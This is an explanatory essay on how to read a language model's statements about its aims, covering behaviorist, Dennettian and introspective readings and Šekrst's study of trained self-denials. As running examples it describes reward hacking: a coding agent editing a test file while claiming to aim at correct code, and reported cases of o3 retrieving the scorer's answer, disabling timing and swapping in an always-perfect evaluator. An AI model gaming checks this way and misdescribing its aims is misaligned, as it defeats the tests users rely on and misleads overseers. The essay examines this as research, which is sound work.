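# What a language model's statements about its aims are evidence of: verbal behavior, inner speech or introspective report

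## Two kinds of text and three ways to read them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of writing, to continue a piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, which write and run programs and edit files with little supervision. Any of these systems will give a fluent answer when a user asks what it is trying to do, and many also write pages of working before they act. Both kinds of text look like evidence of the system's aims, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what they are evidence of. Some treat the text as behavior that needs explaining like any other. Some compare it to inner speech, the silent talk people use to plan and remember. Others take it as the system's report on its own internal states.

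The disagreement has practical consequences. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, mentions that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording the preferences the model states. The value of such a record depends on how the text came about.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The model's input therefore comes to include what it has already written, alongside the user's words.

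As a language model processes a text, it computes numbers called activations for each token, and uses them to compute the probabilities it outputs. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has somewhere over 10,000 activations per token at a single stage of the computation, according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025). Activations change with every text, but the weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training, stay fixed while it runs. Chalmers, a philosopher, connects this with a difference between two ways of believing something. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and in a network the counterpart of that standing belief would be in the weights. The counterpart of a judgment that someone is making at this moment would be in the activations. The same goes for goals, so if a model has anything like a goal,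 we could look for it in both the weights and the activations.

Training comes in two phases. In pretraining, developers show the model hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages and computer code, and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training raises as

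$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the expression depends on whether the text is true or on who wrote it. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because in ordinary writing questions often come in lists.

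Post-training turns the base model into one that answers users. It usually starts with more next-token training, this time on dialogues, chosen or written by people, in which an assistant replies well to a user. Šekrst gives a typical size of about 0.6 billion tokens for this stage, less than one six-thousandth of the 4 trillion used for pretraining. Next, people compare pairs of candidate answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the model toward answers that this network scores highly. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how developers can do without human judges for mathematics and programming by using a program that awards +1 or −1 according to whether the answer is right or the code works. Šekrst points out that nobody checks the model's internal states at any of these stages, and the people and programs that judge the model evaluate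 only its output.

### Answers and reasoning text

A self-report is a statement that a model makes about itself, such as an answer to "what are you trying to do?", whether or not it is true and whatever its source. Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made it a standard technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example questions in the prompt had only bare answers, the model replied 27. When the examples included written-out steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Users had to prompt for such steps in 2022, but later systems, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, produce them before every response. Wei and colleagues wrote that the steps suggest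 how the model might have reached its answer, but that fully characterizing the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

A model writes reasoning text before it acts, and that text is mostly about the task. It usually answers questions about its aims after it has acted, when its input already contains a record of what it did. It could compose a plausible answer from that record, just as any other reader could.

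### What an aim is, and why investigators ask about it

Here, "aim" means whatever state or disposition of the system explains which outcomes its choices favor across situations. Saying that a system has an aim in this sense implies nothing about whether it is conscious. Chalmers notes that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of keeping the temperature at 70 degrees, though few people would say it has a desire. He recommends ascribing goals to AI systems in this undemanding sense so that we can do it without first needing a theory of minds.

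The phrase "across situations" matters most in the definition, because different aims can favor the same outcome in any one case. A programmer who wants working code and one who wants only to pass the tests will act the same way if the tests are thorough and nobody can alter them, but differently if the tests miss a fault or the test file can be edited. A system's choices may also favor no outcome consistently, in which case the system has no aim in this sense, even if it readily generates text that names one.

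Asking a system about its aims takes one question, while finding the pattern in its choices takes many trials in specially designed situations. Šekrst remarks that self-report is the easiest evidence to get and to cite, and she therefore expects people to draw far stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

Reasoning text is also in plain language, which is why Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted". Activations have to be decoded, and aims are especially hard to decode. If a researcher finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even a complete proposition does not show that the system has an aim, since a system can represent a state of affairs because it expects it, is merely supposing it, or is working toward it. Chalmers judged in 2025 that probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information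 off the activations, suit belief-like states and do not obviously extend to goals. A sentence beginning "my goal is" therefore seems to supply the information that is hard to decode, and to settle what the behavior leaves ambiguous.

### The edited test file

The example used throughout is a coding agent that a user asks to fix a faulty program. The project includes a test file with small checks that run the program and compare its results with the expected ones, and one check fails. The agent makes the check pass by editing the test file, without changing the program. When asked its aim, it says "to make the code correct". Its reasoning text, written before the edit, contains the line "the grader only runs these tests".

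The example is invented, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes several real cases like it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. o3 wrote one that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism that would have timed it properly. On a programming contest problem, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score. METR also reports that recent models claim they would never do such things. Yet when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics routine adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered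 that its hacks did fit what the user wanted. The self-reports therefore varied with the question and the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes a milder case in which an agent wrote out the instruction to leave the tests alone and then added its own test file to the test directory.

The edit alone does not show what the agent was aiming for. The agent may have wanted a passing score, or it may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that the test was mistaken and the program was correct. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts every edit to a test file as reward hacking, even when the agent's answer was correct. That is a reasonable way to count acts, but it does not distinguish between these aims.

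The line in the reasoning text does not name an aim either. Taken literally, it is a claim about the grader, and perhaps a true one. An agent that wanted to write correct code could have written it as a warning to itself that passing the tests would prove little, so both strings need interpreting.

To read both texts as verbal behavior is to explain them by the conditions that produced them, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did with human speech. "To make the code correct" is what a helpful programmer would reply, and post-training favors helpful replies, so the agent might well have given the same answer after an honest repair. The line about the grader may also come from training. When a checking program assigns the rewards, text about what the program checks could easily come before high scores and so become more frequent. Such text is still informative. Šekrst calls a model's statements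 about itself excellent evidence of where they came from, and an investigator might learn something about how the developer trained the agent from the line about the grader.

The comparison with inner speech suits the reasoning text better than the answer. Once the agent had written "the grader only runs these tests", that line was part of its input, so the tokens that made up the edit could depend on it. On this reading, the line is part of the process that led to the edit, as a carried digit is part of working out a sum on paper, and is therefore the place to look for why the edit happened. The reply "to make the code correct" came after the edit, so it could not have influenced it. It could still influence what the agent does next, because it is then part of the input too.

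On the introspective reading, the reply matters most. Suppose some state in the agent's activations or weights inclines it toward correct code. If that state helped, in the right way, to produce the words "to make the code correct", then the words are a report of that state, and the edit starts to look like a misjudgment about the test. But if the words came only from general knowledge of what programmers want, they are not a report about this agent, even if they happen to be true.

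### Taking a speaker's word and reading a sign

A man says in a hoarse voice that he is perfectly well. One friend treats this as testimony and believes him, trusting him to know and to be honest. Another notices the hoarseness and takes the utterance as a sign that he is ill.

The philosopher Edward Craig marked this difference by separating informants from mere sources of information. Petruzella (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems in *The Inconsistency Critique* and gives the thermometer as an example of a mere source. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. *Getting Told and Being Believed*, a paper on testimony, argues that believing a speaker differs from believing a statement, and that a speaker who tells someone something offers a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Even for human speakers, it is disputed when such a reason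 is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) notes that speakers sometimes assert falsehoods and are sometimes insincere, and asks when someone's word alone can justify a belief.

Taking the coding agent's word would mean believing that it aimed at correct code because it said so. It is doubtful that a model can give its word in this sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies, since it is not a speaker who takes responsibility for the claim. Petruzella replies that people argue with chatbots, accept their retractions and cite them as sources, but refuse to treat their output as testimony about the system's own inner states. He holds that this exception needs a principled defense. The obvious defense is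 that anyone can check a date in a reference book, while nothing comparable exists for an inner state. Petruzella grants the asymmetry but thinks it less decisive than it looks. For aims, at least, he has a point. Aims as defined above show in choices, which an investigator can test, so a statement about aims is easier to check than a statement about feelings. He also asks only for an unprejudiced evaluation of what the system says about itself, and leaves open how much belief it deserves.

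An investigator can read the reply as a sign without assuming that anyone vouches for its truth. The investigator looks for what usually accompanies such a reply, so a false reply may still be a good sign. If agents that had edited test files wrote "to make the code correct" far more often than agents that had not, those words would be evidence of an edit.

The introspective reading therefore does not depend on testimony either. Šekrst sets two conditions for a machine's statement to count as evidence of what it says about the machine. The statement must be about the machine that produces it, and it must be connected to the state it reports. Honesty is not one of the conditions, and a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though a thermometer cannot be honest. None of the models she studied met both conditions, but they were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and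 she does not claim that her data settle the matter for large commercial systems.

All three readings can be true of the same string. "The grader only runs these tests" could be a phrase that training made likely, a step the edit depended on, and the product of a state present in the activations when the agent wrote it. The readings support different inferences. On the verbal-behavior reading alone, the line is evidence about the agent's training and about whatever else tends to accompany such lines. If the line is also inner speech, then without it the agent might have left the test file alone. Only the introspective reading, if it is right, would let an investigator learn of an aim by asking the agent before it had acted on that aim.

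## The statement as verbal behavior

Skinner explained speech like any other behavior, by a person's circumstances and by what has followed the same action before. A consequence that makes an action more likely in future is a reinforcement. Speech differs from reaching for a cup mainly in that its reinforcement comes through other people, since saying "water" brings a glass only if someone hears and fetches it. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) extended this account to purposes, reducing a speaker's intention to such links between words and consequences. On this view, a language model's statement "My aim is to help you" is also behavior, and what an investigator can learn from it depends on the conditions that produced it.

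### One sentence in three classes

Skinner classified utterances by their causes, so the same words can belong to different classes on different occasions. A child says "Candy!" because the word has brought candy before, and says it more readily after going without. Skinner called this kind of utterance a mand, as in "command" and "demand". A mand can look like a report. A guest may say "I'm thirsty" to get a drink, and this will probably work better than "Water!" because listeners come to resent orders.

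A tact is an utterance that an object or event prompts. A child learns to say "doll" when a doll is there because adults then approve. Approval is welcome whatever the child wants, so the word comes to depend on the doll and hardly at all on the child's needs. A tact is therefore evidence of the surroundings, unlike a mand, which is evidence of the speaker's condition whatever the surroundings.

An intraverbal is a response to other words. People say "four" on hearing "two plus two", "Paris" on hearing "the capital of France", and often "fine, thank you" on hearing "how are you?". Skinner thought that much of what people know works this way. When a modern historian says that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the historian is responding to other sentences, which are connected to Caesar only through a long chain of earlier ones.

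"My aim is to help you" could belong to any of these classes. Suppose a coding agent needs its user's permission to open a folder. If the agent produces the sentence often while waiting and rarely once it has permission, the sentence is working as a mand. This would be evidence that the agent aims to get into the folder, but not that it has the aim the sentence names. The sentence would be a tact if a state of the system that favors helpful outcomes evoked it, so that a system without that state would be less likely to produce it in the same circumstances. It would be an intraverbal if the question "what are you trying to do?" were enough to evoke it, because similar answers have followed similar questions in the training text.

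The intraverbal explanation assumes the least, because next-token training consists of learning which words follow which. But Skinner did not think anyone could tell a statement's class from the words alone, and he expected several causes to act at once. The introduction to the 2020 edition of his book gives the example of a customer who orders coffee because of the smell, the printed menu and the waitress's question, as well as a wish for coffee. To find out what a self-report depends on, an investigator has to change the possible causes one at a time and see whether the report changes.

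### Learning to report what nobody else can see

Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, argued that people learn to speak about private events from how other speakers respond to them. It is hard to see how they learn this, because other speakers cannot observe those events. Adults can teach "doll" because they see the doll too, and can correct a child who says it of a bear, but they cannot see a toothache. If an aim is a state inside the speaker, learning to report it raises the same difficulty.

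In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner described four ways people learn to describe private events. Adults can rely on an outward event that usually accompanies the private one, as when a parent sees a child take a hard knock and teaches "that hurts". They can also rely on other behavior, accepting "my tooth aches" from someone who is groaning and holding their jaw. Speakers also extend public words to private events by analogy, as when they call themselves "agitated" or "depressed". And people who have learned to describe their own visible actions can go on describing them when the actions have become too slight for others to notice.

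All of these practices let errors in. People hold their jaws for other reasons, and an analogy may rest on a likeness that nobody can specify. Nobody can refute a man who claims a headache to avoid a chore. Skinner thought speakers are in much the same position when they describe themselves, as when people notice how much they have eaten and say "I was hungrier than I thought". In an excerpt from the 1945 paper in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he gives this as the reason words for private events have never settled into a stable vocabulary.

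The argument weakens reports of aims less than reports of pains. Skinner expected self-reports to be most reliable when speakers describe their own behavior, and aims show in behavior. An adult who watches a child stretch toward a shelf can teach the child to say "I'm trying to reach the jar", and can object if the child says it, then climbs on a chair and ignores the jar.

Post-training has no equivalent of this. A writer who composes an example dialogue and has the assistant say "my aim is to help you" is not observing an assistant's behavior. A grader who prefers that answer to another sees only the two answers, and nothing that corresponds to the groan or the hand on the jaw. Šekrst imagines a model that has inner states and falsely denies some of them. Nothing in the training would reveal the error, so the model would go on denying those states at the same rate.

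The same holds for aims. If two versions of an agent both answer "to make the code correct" but only one regularly edits test files, graders who see only the answers will reward both equally. Developers could in principle grade what a model says about its aims against what it does over many tasks, as the adult does with the jar, but the stages that Šekrst describes do not include this. Researchers can read a model's activations, but graders do not look at them, so the activations remain private during grading. Skinner similarly thought that physiologists might one day expose people's private events in the laboratory, but that these events would remain private in ordinary conversation, where people learn to speak.

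In *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, the behavior analysts Schlinger, Blakely and Xiang extend this account to reasoning text, which they describe as a chain of verbal responses that reward has strengthened. When only the final answer earns a reward, every step on the way to a right answer becomes more likely, including the faulty ones. They offer this as an interpretation, without an experiment. If they are right, reward could have made the line "the grader only runs these tests" more frequent even if writing it never helped the agent pass. A developer who graded each step might train the line away without changing what the agent does to the test file.

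### Where a denial comes from

Skinner could only conjecture about most speakers' histories. Šekrst's study, from September 2026, reconstructs part of the history of a few language models. To find out when in training a model acquires sentences such as "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness", she chose two families of models whose developers had released intermediate versions and training data. From the Pythia family, she tested a model with 410 million parameters at 34 points during pretraining and one with 1.4 billion at two points. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text that predates the spread of AI assistants. She also tested OLMo 2, with one billion parameters, at 32 points during pretraining, after training on example dialogues, after training to favor the preferred answer in pairs of answers, and in its released form. As a close stand-in for its pretraining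 text, she used Dolma, which does contain assistant transcripts.

She wrote 40 test items and froze them before the main runs. Twelve of them measure which next word the model finds probable, for example after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Ten compare the probabilities of matched sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". Eight are ordinary chat requests. The other ten are claims that a model might make about itself, most of them about inner life, and she put each one to the models in five frames:

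- a bare question, such as "Are you conscious?"
- a story in which someone puts the question to a chatbot
- a quotation of the claim, followed by a request to say what generated it
- a third-person account of the model being asked
- the question again, after a statement that the system has "no inner life whatsoever"

She took 25 continuations for each combination, about 90,000 in all, and a program that looks for certain words and phrases sorted them into denials, assertions, hedges and evasions. She also counted phrases in the four bodies of training text. Some of the counts, per billion tokens, are these:

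| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The figures for the preference pairs cover rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so they show that the phrases were present, not that graders liked them. Still, the stock phrases of an AI assistant are rare or absent in the text from which the models learned English, and very common in the much smaller collections that people compiled for post-training.

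Dolma contains chatbot transcripts, so Šekrst predicted that OLMo 2 would pick up the denials from it, but over four trillion tokens it did not. At the end of pretraining, "feelings" had a probability of 0.0013 among six candidate words to follow "As an AI language model, I don't have", and "access" had 0.96, as one would expect from a model trained on many complaints about having no access to something. After the example dialogues, "feelings" had a probability of 0.25 and "access" 0.24. The pretrained model did not speak as a chatbot by default, although it could already write the part of one, and 74 percent of its first-person statements about being an AI came in the story frame.

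The released model answered "Are you conscious?" with a denial 23 times out of 25. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted that it was conscious 19 times out of 25. The same instruction had produced only 3 assertions when the model had been trained on the example dialogues alone, so the later training made it more likely to claim consciousness under this prompt. But the preference training alone had halved such claims in reply to bare questions. When asked for a one-word answer without hedging, which gives no hint of the answer the experimenter wants, the model denied being conscious 15 times and asserted it 9 times.

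The frames had a similar effect. Across the ten claims, the released model produced denials in 59 percent of continuations to the bare question, in 92 percent when the prompt had stated that the model had no inner life, and in 2.4 percent when the question was about a quoted sentence. With 25 samples per chat request, the margins are wide (57 to 89 percent for the 19 assertions), but the difference between two assertions in one condition and 19 in the other is too large to be due to chance.

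Removing the chat template had the largest effect. The template is the set of markers, hidden from users, that the software running an assistant puts around each message to show whose turn it is. The example dialogues carry the same markers. When Šekrst ran the post-trained models again on plain text without the markers, the released model's assertions in reply to the bare question rose from 8 to 32 percent, close to the pretrained model's 30 percent. Its denials after the statement about having no inner life fell from 92 to 49 percent, compared with 54 percent before post-training. Part of the change may have occurred because plain text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats.

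This would probably not surprise a behaviorist. Skinner held that an audience controls almost all speech, because people who talk when nobody is there get no response and eventually stop. The markers affect the model roughly as a listener's arrival affects a person, since in post-training they accompanied the text that people had chosen or graded.

### Reference and causation

Šekrst sets two conditions for believing what a machine says about itself. The statement must be about the machine, which she calls reference, and the reported state must help to produce the statement, which she calls causation. Reference fails when "I" does not stand for the system. For example, a pretrained model that continues an interview will write "I" for the person interviewed. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and Šekrst read all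 62 and judged them accidental.

The case is less clear after post-training. Šekrst allows that an assistant's "I" may well refer to the deployed system, but she objects that the descriptions change with the frame and so do not add up to one account. When she asked the released model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by the river and birdsong. The obvious explanation is that the model was trained on many human diaries. Šekrst argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that the model's denials come from training on many assistant transcripts.

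To explain the causal condition, she compares a person who says that it is raining with a recording of the same words. The person's remark is evidence about today's weather, which the recording is not, because the rain is part of why the person made it. A report meets the condition if a different state would have led to a different report, given the same prompt.

Skeptics usually cite training as a reason to discount a model's claims to have feelings. Šekrst argues that it counts equally against a model's denials, since the same process produced them. A company that quotes its assistant's denial as reassurance is in effect quoting its own training data. She concedes that this doesn't affect a skeptic who never relied on such denials. By the same reasoning, training counts equally against "I have no goals of my own", "I want to keep existing" and "my aim is to help you" as evidence of a model's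 aims.

That last step goes beyond her data. Her questions were mostly about consciousness, and her models are far smaller than a commercial assistant, although she cites a survey of 115 models from more than 25 providers in which denial was a stable trait. One of her ten claims, that the model has preferences of its own, comes close to the subject of aims. Telling the released model that it had no inner life made it deny each of the ten claims more often. But a general question about preferences differs from asking a coding agent what it was trying to do when it edited a file, because an investigator can check the agent's answer against its other choices.

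### Chomsky's objection

The standard objection to Skinner's approach comes from a 1959 review of his book by the linguist Noam Chomsky. In the review, reprinted as *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)* (Chomsky, 2024), he grants that Skinner's terms have a clear sense in the laboratory. When a rat presses a bar, gets a food pellet and then presses more often, the experimenter can state exactly what the stimulus, the response and the reinforcement were.

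Chomsky objects that the terms lose this sense outside the laboratory. When someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the word to some subtle property of the picture. If the same person had said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, Skinner would have had to name a different property. We learn what the stimulus was only by hearing the response, so we can't use the stimulus to predict the response. Skinner also wrote that people talk to themselves, and write for readers centuries in the future, because of the reinforcement. Chomsky concluded that saying something reinforces a person had come to mean only that the person wants it or likes it. If he is right, the behavioral reading doesn't help an investigator of aims, because wanting is what the investigator set out to explain.

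Language models give Skinner's defenders a better reply than they had in 1959. The stimulus is a list of tokens, which an experimenter can record, change in one place, and present again to a model with the same weights, as Šekrst did with her frames. Where post-training uses rewards, a reinforcement is a number that changes the weights by a known rule. The speaker's history is stored in files that anyone with access can search. Šekrst searched them and traced the phrase "as an AI language model" to a particular collection of dialogues, which she could not have done for a human speaker's favorite phrase.

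This reply works only where developers publish their training data, and the companies behind the leading assistants do not. Knowing what a model was trained on is also not enough to predict what it will say. Dolma contained the stock denials, but the model trained on it did not adopt them. Šekrst also found that OLMo 2 gave mental sentences about itself a slightly higher probability than matched sentences about others before post-training, and a lower one afterwards. The training texts had shifted in the same direction on average, but when she compared seven of the sentences individually, the change in the texts did not predict the change in the model. The correlation was −0.38, whereas a frequency explanation needs a positive one, though she drew no conclusion from so few sentences. Chomsky wrote that predicting what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do requires knowledge of its internal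 structure as well as of what acts on it from outside, and this remains true when the training data can be searched.

*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?*, a preprint, goes further than this reply and argues that these models' fluency undermines Chomsky's own theory, because it shows that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial role. The first claim is stronger, though a system that needed trillions of tokens does not show how a child learns from far fewer. The second is doubtful. Models become fluent during pretraining, when nobody rewards their responses, and in Šekrst's study the denials appeared with training on example dialogues, which also works by prediction. Preference training came later and changed how often the model used them. A defender of Skinner could count every correct prediction as a reinforcement, but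 that stretches the word in just the way Chomsky complained of.

### Learned words and present causes

Training explains why a speaker has certain words available, but it leaves open what prompts the speaker to use them on a given occasion. A complete history of "my aim is to help you", from the first dialogue that contained it to the last adjustment of the weights, would therefore not show that nothing inside the model corresponds to the sentence. Šekrst does not draw that conclusion even about the denials that she traced. People learn all their words for feelings from others. A full account of how a man learned the word "toothache" need not mention the tooth that hurts today, yet that tooth is why he says the word today.

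In humans, there is separate evidence that inner states cause reports. People report stronger sensations when the cause is stronger, and brain damage can break this link. Šekrst knows of no such evidence for the models she studied. She therefore concludes that nobody has shown their reports to meet the causation condition, which leaves open whether they do.

Every token a model writes is computed from its activations, so some internal state contributes to every statement it makes. The state that a statement describes may or may not contribute to it. Šekrst discusses an experiment in which researchers took the average difference in activations between answers that claim consciousness and answers that deny it, then added that difference to a model's activations as it ran. The model then claimed to be conscious. In her view, this shows only that the report depends on a disposition to give that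 report, and investigators must identify the reported state by some means other than the report. Skinner raised a similar worry in 1945. In another excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he objects that people infer a private event from the report of it, whereas in a science of behavior investigators should identify the stimulus independently and predict the report.

For the coding agent, an investigator would first have to find a state that inclines it toward correct code, without relying on anything the agent says about itself. The investigator would then alter that state, ask the same question, and see whether the agent still answers "to make the code correct". Researchers have begun to run such experiments with simple concepts, by adding a concept's activation pattern to a running model. Šekrst points out that her own models could be tested this way, but that a negative result would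 be hard to interpret, since a model with a billion parameters may be too small to introspect at all.

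## Dennett's heterophenomenology

Skinner objected to inferring a private event from someone's report of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a way to use the report as evidence without making that inference, which he called heterophenomenology. An investigator lists what a person believes about his or her own mind, tries to explain why the person believes it, and leaves open whether the beliefs are true. Phenomenology is the description of experience as it seems to the person having it, and "hetero" means other, because the investigator is describing someone else's experience. Dennett designed the method for research on human consciousness, but an investigator can list a speaker's beliefs about its aims in the same way.

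### From sounds to a subject's world

Dennett is cautious because people are often wrong about their own experience. He notes in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that most people are surprised that they cannot identify a playing card until it is almost directly in front of them. Asked beforehand, they would probably have claimed to see more detail at the edges of their vision. He thinks people infer that they must see detail everywhere because they never notice a blank, and then mistake this inference for an observation.

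Behaviorists dealt with such errors by keeping mental events out of the data. Dennett accepts that rule, but not the conclusion that science can't study mental events. He points out that black holes and genes are not among the data either, and scientists have good theories of both.

The investigator begins by recording the sound, video and perhaps brain activity of a session, and counts nothing else as data. At this point they treat the subject's voice as just noise, which physics could in principle explain as it explains the noise of a car engine.

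Next, Dennett would have three stenographers transcribe the tape separately, to keep the experimenter's hopes out of the transcript and to show how far different listeners agree. Even transcription involves interpretation. If a subject says that a spot is moving "from reft to light", the stenographers will type "from left to right", because they know English and can tell what the speaker meant, which they couldn't do with pig grunts.

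The investigator then reads the transcript as a series of speech acts, such as reports, questions and corrections. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, treats a subject's reports as expressions of belief, so the investigator can list what the subject believes about their experience. The list describes the subject's heterophenomenological world, the world as the subject takes it to be. Dennett compares this to reading a novel, where a reader can establish that a character lives alone and distrusts her brother without wondering whether any of it happened.

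The investigator waits until after that to ask why the subject has each belief, which may be true, false, or true only as a metaphor. Dennett's main example is a set of experiments by the psychologist Roger Shepard and his students. Subjects had to decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and most said they did it by rotating one drawing in their mind's eye. Shepard varied the angle and timed the answers. The time rose in a straight line with the angle, as it would if subjects were turning something at about 60 degrees per second. Other psychologists soon proposed different processes that would take the same time, and researchers were still arguing about the explanation when Dennett wrote.

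Skinner would have asked which circumstances made the words "I rotated it" likely, without attributing a belief to the subject. A trusting investigator would have concluded that there was an image and it turned. Dennett's investigator records that it seems to the subject that an image turned, then looks for what made it seem so. Dennett admits that this is a strange way to treat people. If someone burst into his laboratory to warn him that the building was on fire, he would have to write down that the subject believes it is.

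### The intentional stance

Reading a transcript as speech acts means attributing beliefs to the speaker, and nobody knows what beliefs consist of in the brain. Dennett avoids this problem by taking what he calls the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting what a system does by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and mostly acts rationally on them. An engineer could instead predict when an alarm clock will ring from the way its parts push on one another (the physical stance), or from the fact that someone designed it to ring at the time set on the dial (the design stance). The intentional stance becomes useful when a system is too complicated to predict in either of these ways.

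On Dennett's view, a belief is something like horsepower. Engines differ in horsepower, and we can measure it, but it isn't a part of the engine. Similarly, he thinks an attributed belief describes the state of the whole subject and need not match any one part of the brain. Aims fit this view well because they show in a system's choices. But attributing an aim requires a good deal of behavior as evidence. If the attribution explains one sentence and predicts nothing else, there is little reason to make it.

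### Objections and replies

The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that researchers do not suspend judgment but rely heavily on subjects' beliefs about their own experience. Dennett answers that subjects always said they were rotating images, so if psychologists had simply believed them, Shepard would have had nothing to test in his rotation experiments. Researchers who study illusions of size do rely on subjects to tell them which shape looks bigger, but they do not conclude that the subject's brain contains two images of different sizes.

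Chalmers prefers what the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which accepts a report as a guide to the subject's experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. When Dennett asked for an experiment that this attitude allows and his own method rules out, Chalmers conceded that both views can accommodate the same experiments and said they differ over how to interpret the results. So in practice they disagree about whether to believe a report before anyone has checked it. Believing people is a reasonable default, since most of us have a lifetime of evidence that others usually describe their headaches and moods sensibly. We have no such evidence about language models, and Šekrst's finding that their answers change with the framing of the question is a specific reason for doubt. Someone who shares Chalmers's attitude should therefore also withhold belief from a model's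 self-reports, at least for now.

A more serious complaint is that the method leaves out experience itself. Joseph Levine argued that a theory must account for conscious experiences, not merely our judgments about them, and Chalmers agrees that experience is what researchers mainly want to know about. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, adds that Dennett denies the real existence of experienced qualities such as redness and itchiness. Dennett favors an austere theory of consciousness, but he presents it as one of many theories that the method leaves open. He answers Levine by considering the two ways experiences and beliefs about them could differ. If people have experiences that they do not believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to the investigator. If people believe in experiences that they do not have, the belief is what needs explaining.

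This reply shows that Levine's proposal would not give investigators any more data. It does not show that a theory of the beliefs would also explain the experiences, which Dennett's critics doubt. The objection matters less for aims, because an investigator can discover an aim from a system's choices even if the system does not believe it has that aim.

Dennett discusses a case in which people's behavior and reports diverge. Experimenters flash a word on a screen and cover it at once with a pattern. Subjects sincerely deny having seen any word. But when asked to complete a word that begins "fri", those who were shown "cold" tend to write "frigid" and those who were shown "scared" tend to write "fright". Perhaps they saw the word and immediately forgot it, or perhaps it affected them without their ever being conscious of it. Chalmers suggested that Dennett's view gives little reason to prefer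 either explanation. Dennett replied that he is neutral only at the start, and that a theory well supported by other experiments could settle the question. The subjects would then learn from the theory whether they had been conscious of the word.

Dennett holds that people are often wrong about what is happening in them, yet he gives them complete authority over how things seem to them. He compares this to an author's authority over a fictional world. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience* (2006) that an author can't be wrong about a character because there are no facts to be wrong about, so the comparison seems to imply that there are no facts about experience either. Schwitzgebel later distinguished between seeming as what people judge their experience to be, over which they have almost unchallengeable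 authority, and seeming as the experience behind the judgment, over which they have no special authority. According to the blog post *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology* (2009), Dennett endorsed this reading in an email to Schwitzgebel. Even authority over one's own judgments requires someone who makes them, and with a language model it is hard to tell who that would be.

### Who is the subject?

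The early steps are easier with a model than with a person, because a computer can record the exact text without stenographers. But the record must include everything the model received, such as instructions the user does not see and the chat markers, which made a large difference in Šekrst's study.

Heterophenomenology becomes harder to apply to a language model when the investigator starts to interpret its statements. Dennett admits that interpretation presupposes an intentional system capable of meaningful communication. With a human subject it is obvious which system that is, but with a model there are at least three candidates: the trained network, a single conversation, and the character the network is playing. Šekrst's reference condition, that a statement must be about the machine that produces it, raises much the same problem.

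The trained network is the obvious candidate for the subject of Dennett's method, but its beliefs are hard to list because it contradicts itself. In *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, de Lima Prestes asked five small models 21 questions such as "Do you have intentions?", ten times each, in a new session each time. Contradictions were common among the 1,050 answers, often because a model described itself as a mere mechanism in one place and used human-sounding phrases in another. No model gave a coherent account of itself across repetitions. Some variation was to be expected, since the largest model was Mistral 7B Instruct and the software chose each next word partly at random. The classifier that identified contradictions may also have misjudged some answers. Still, a person who answered so inconsistently would be a poor subject for Dennett's method.

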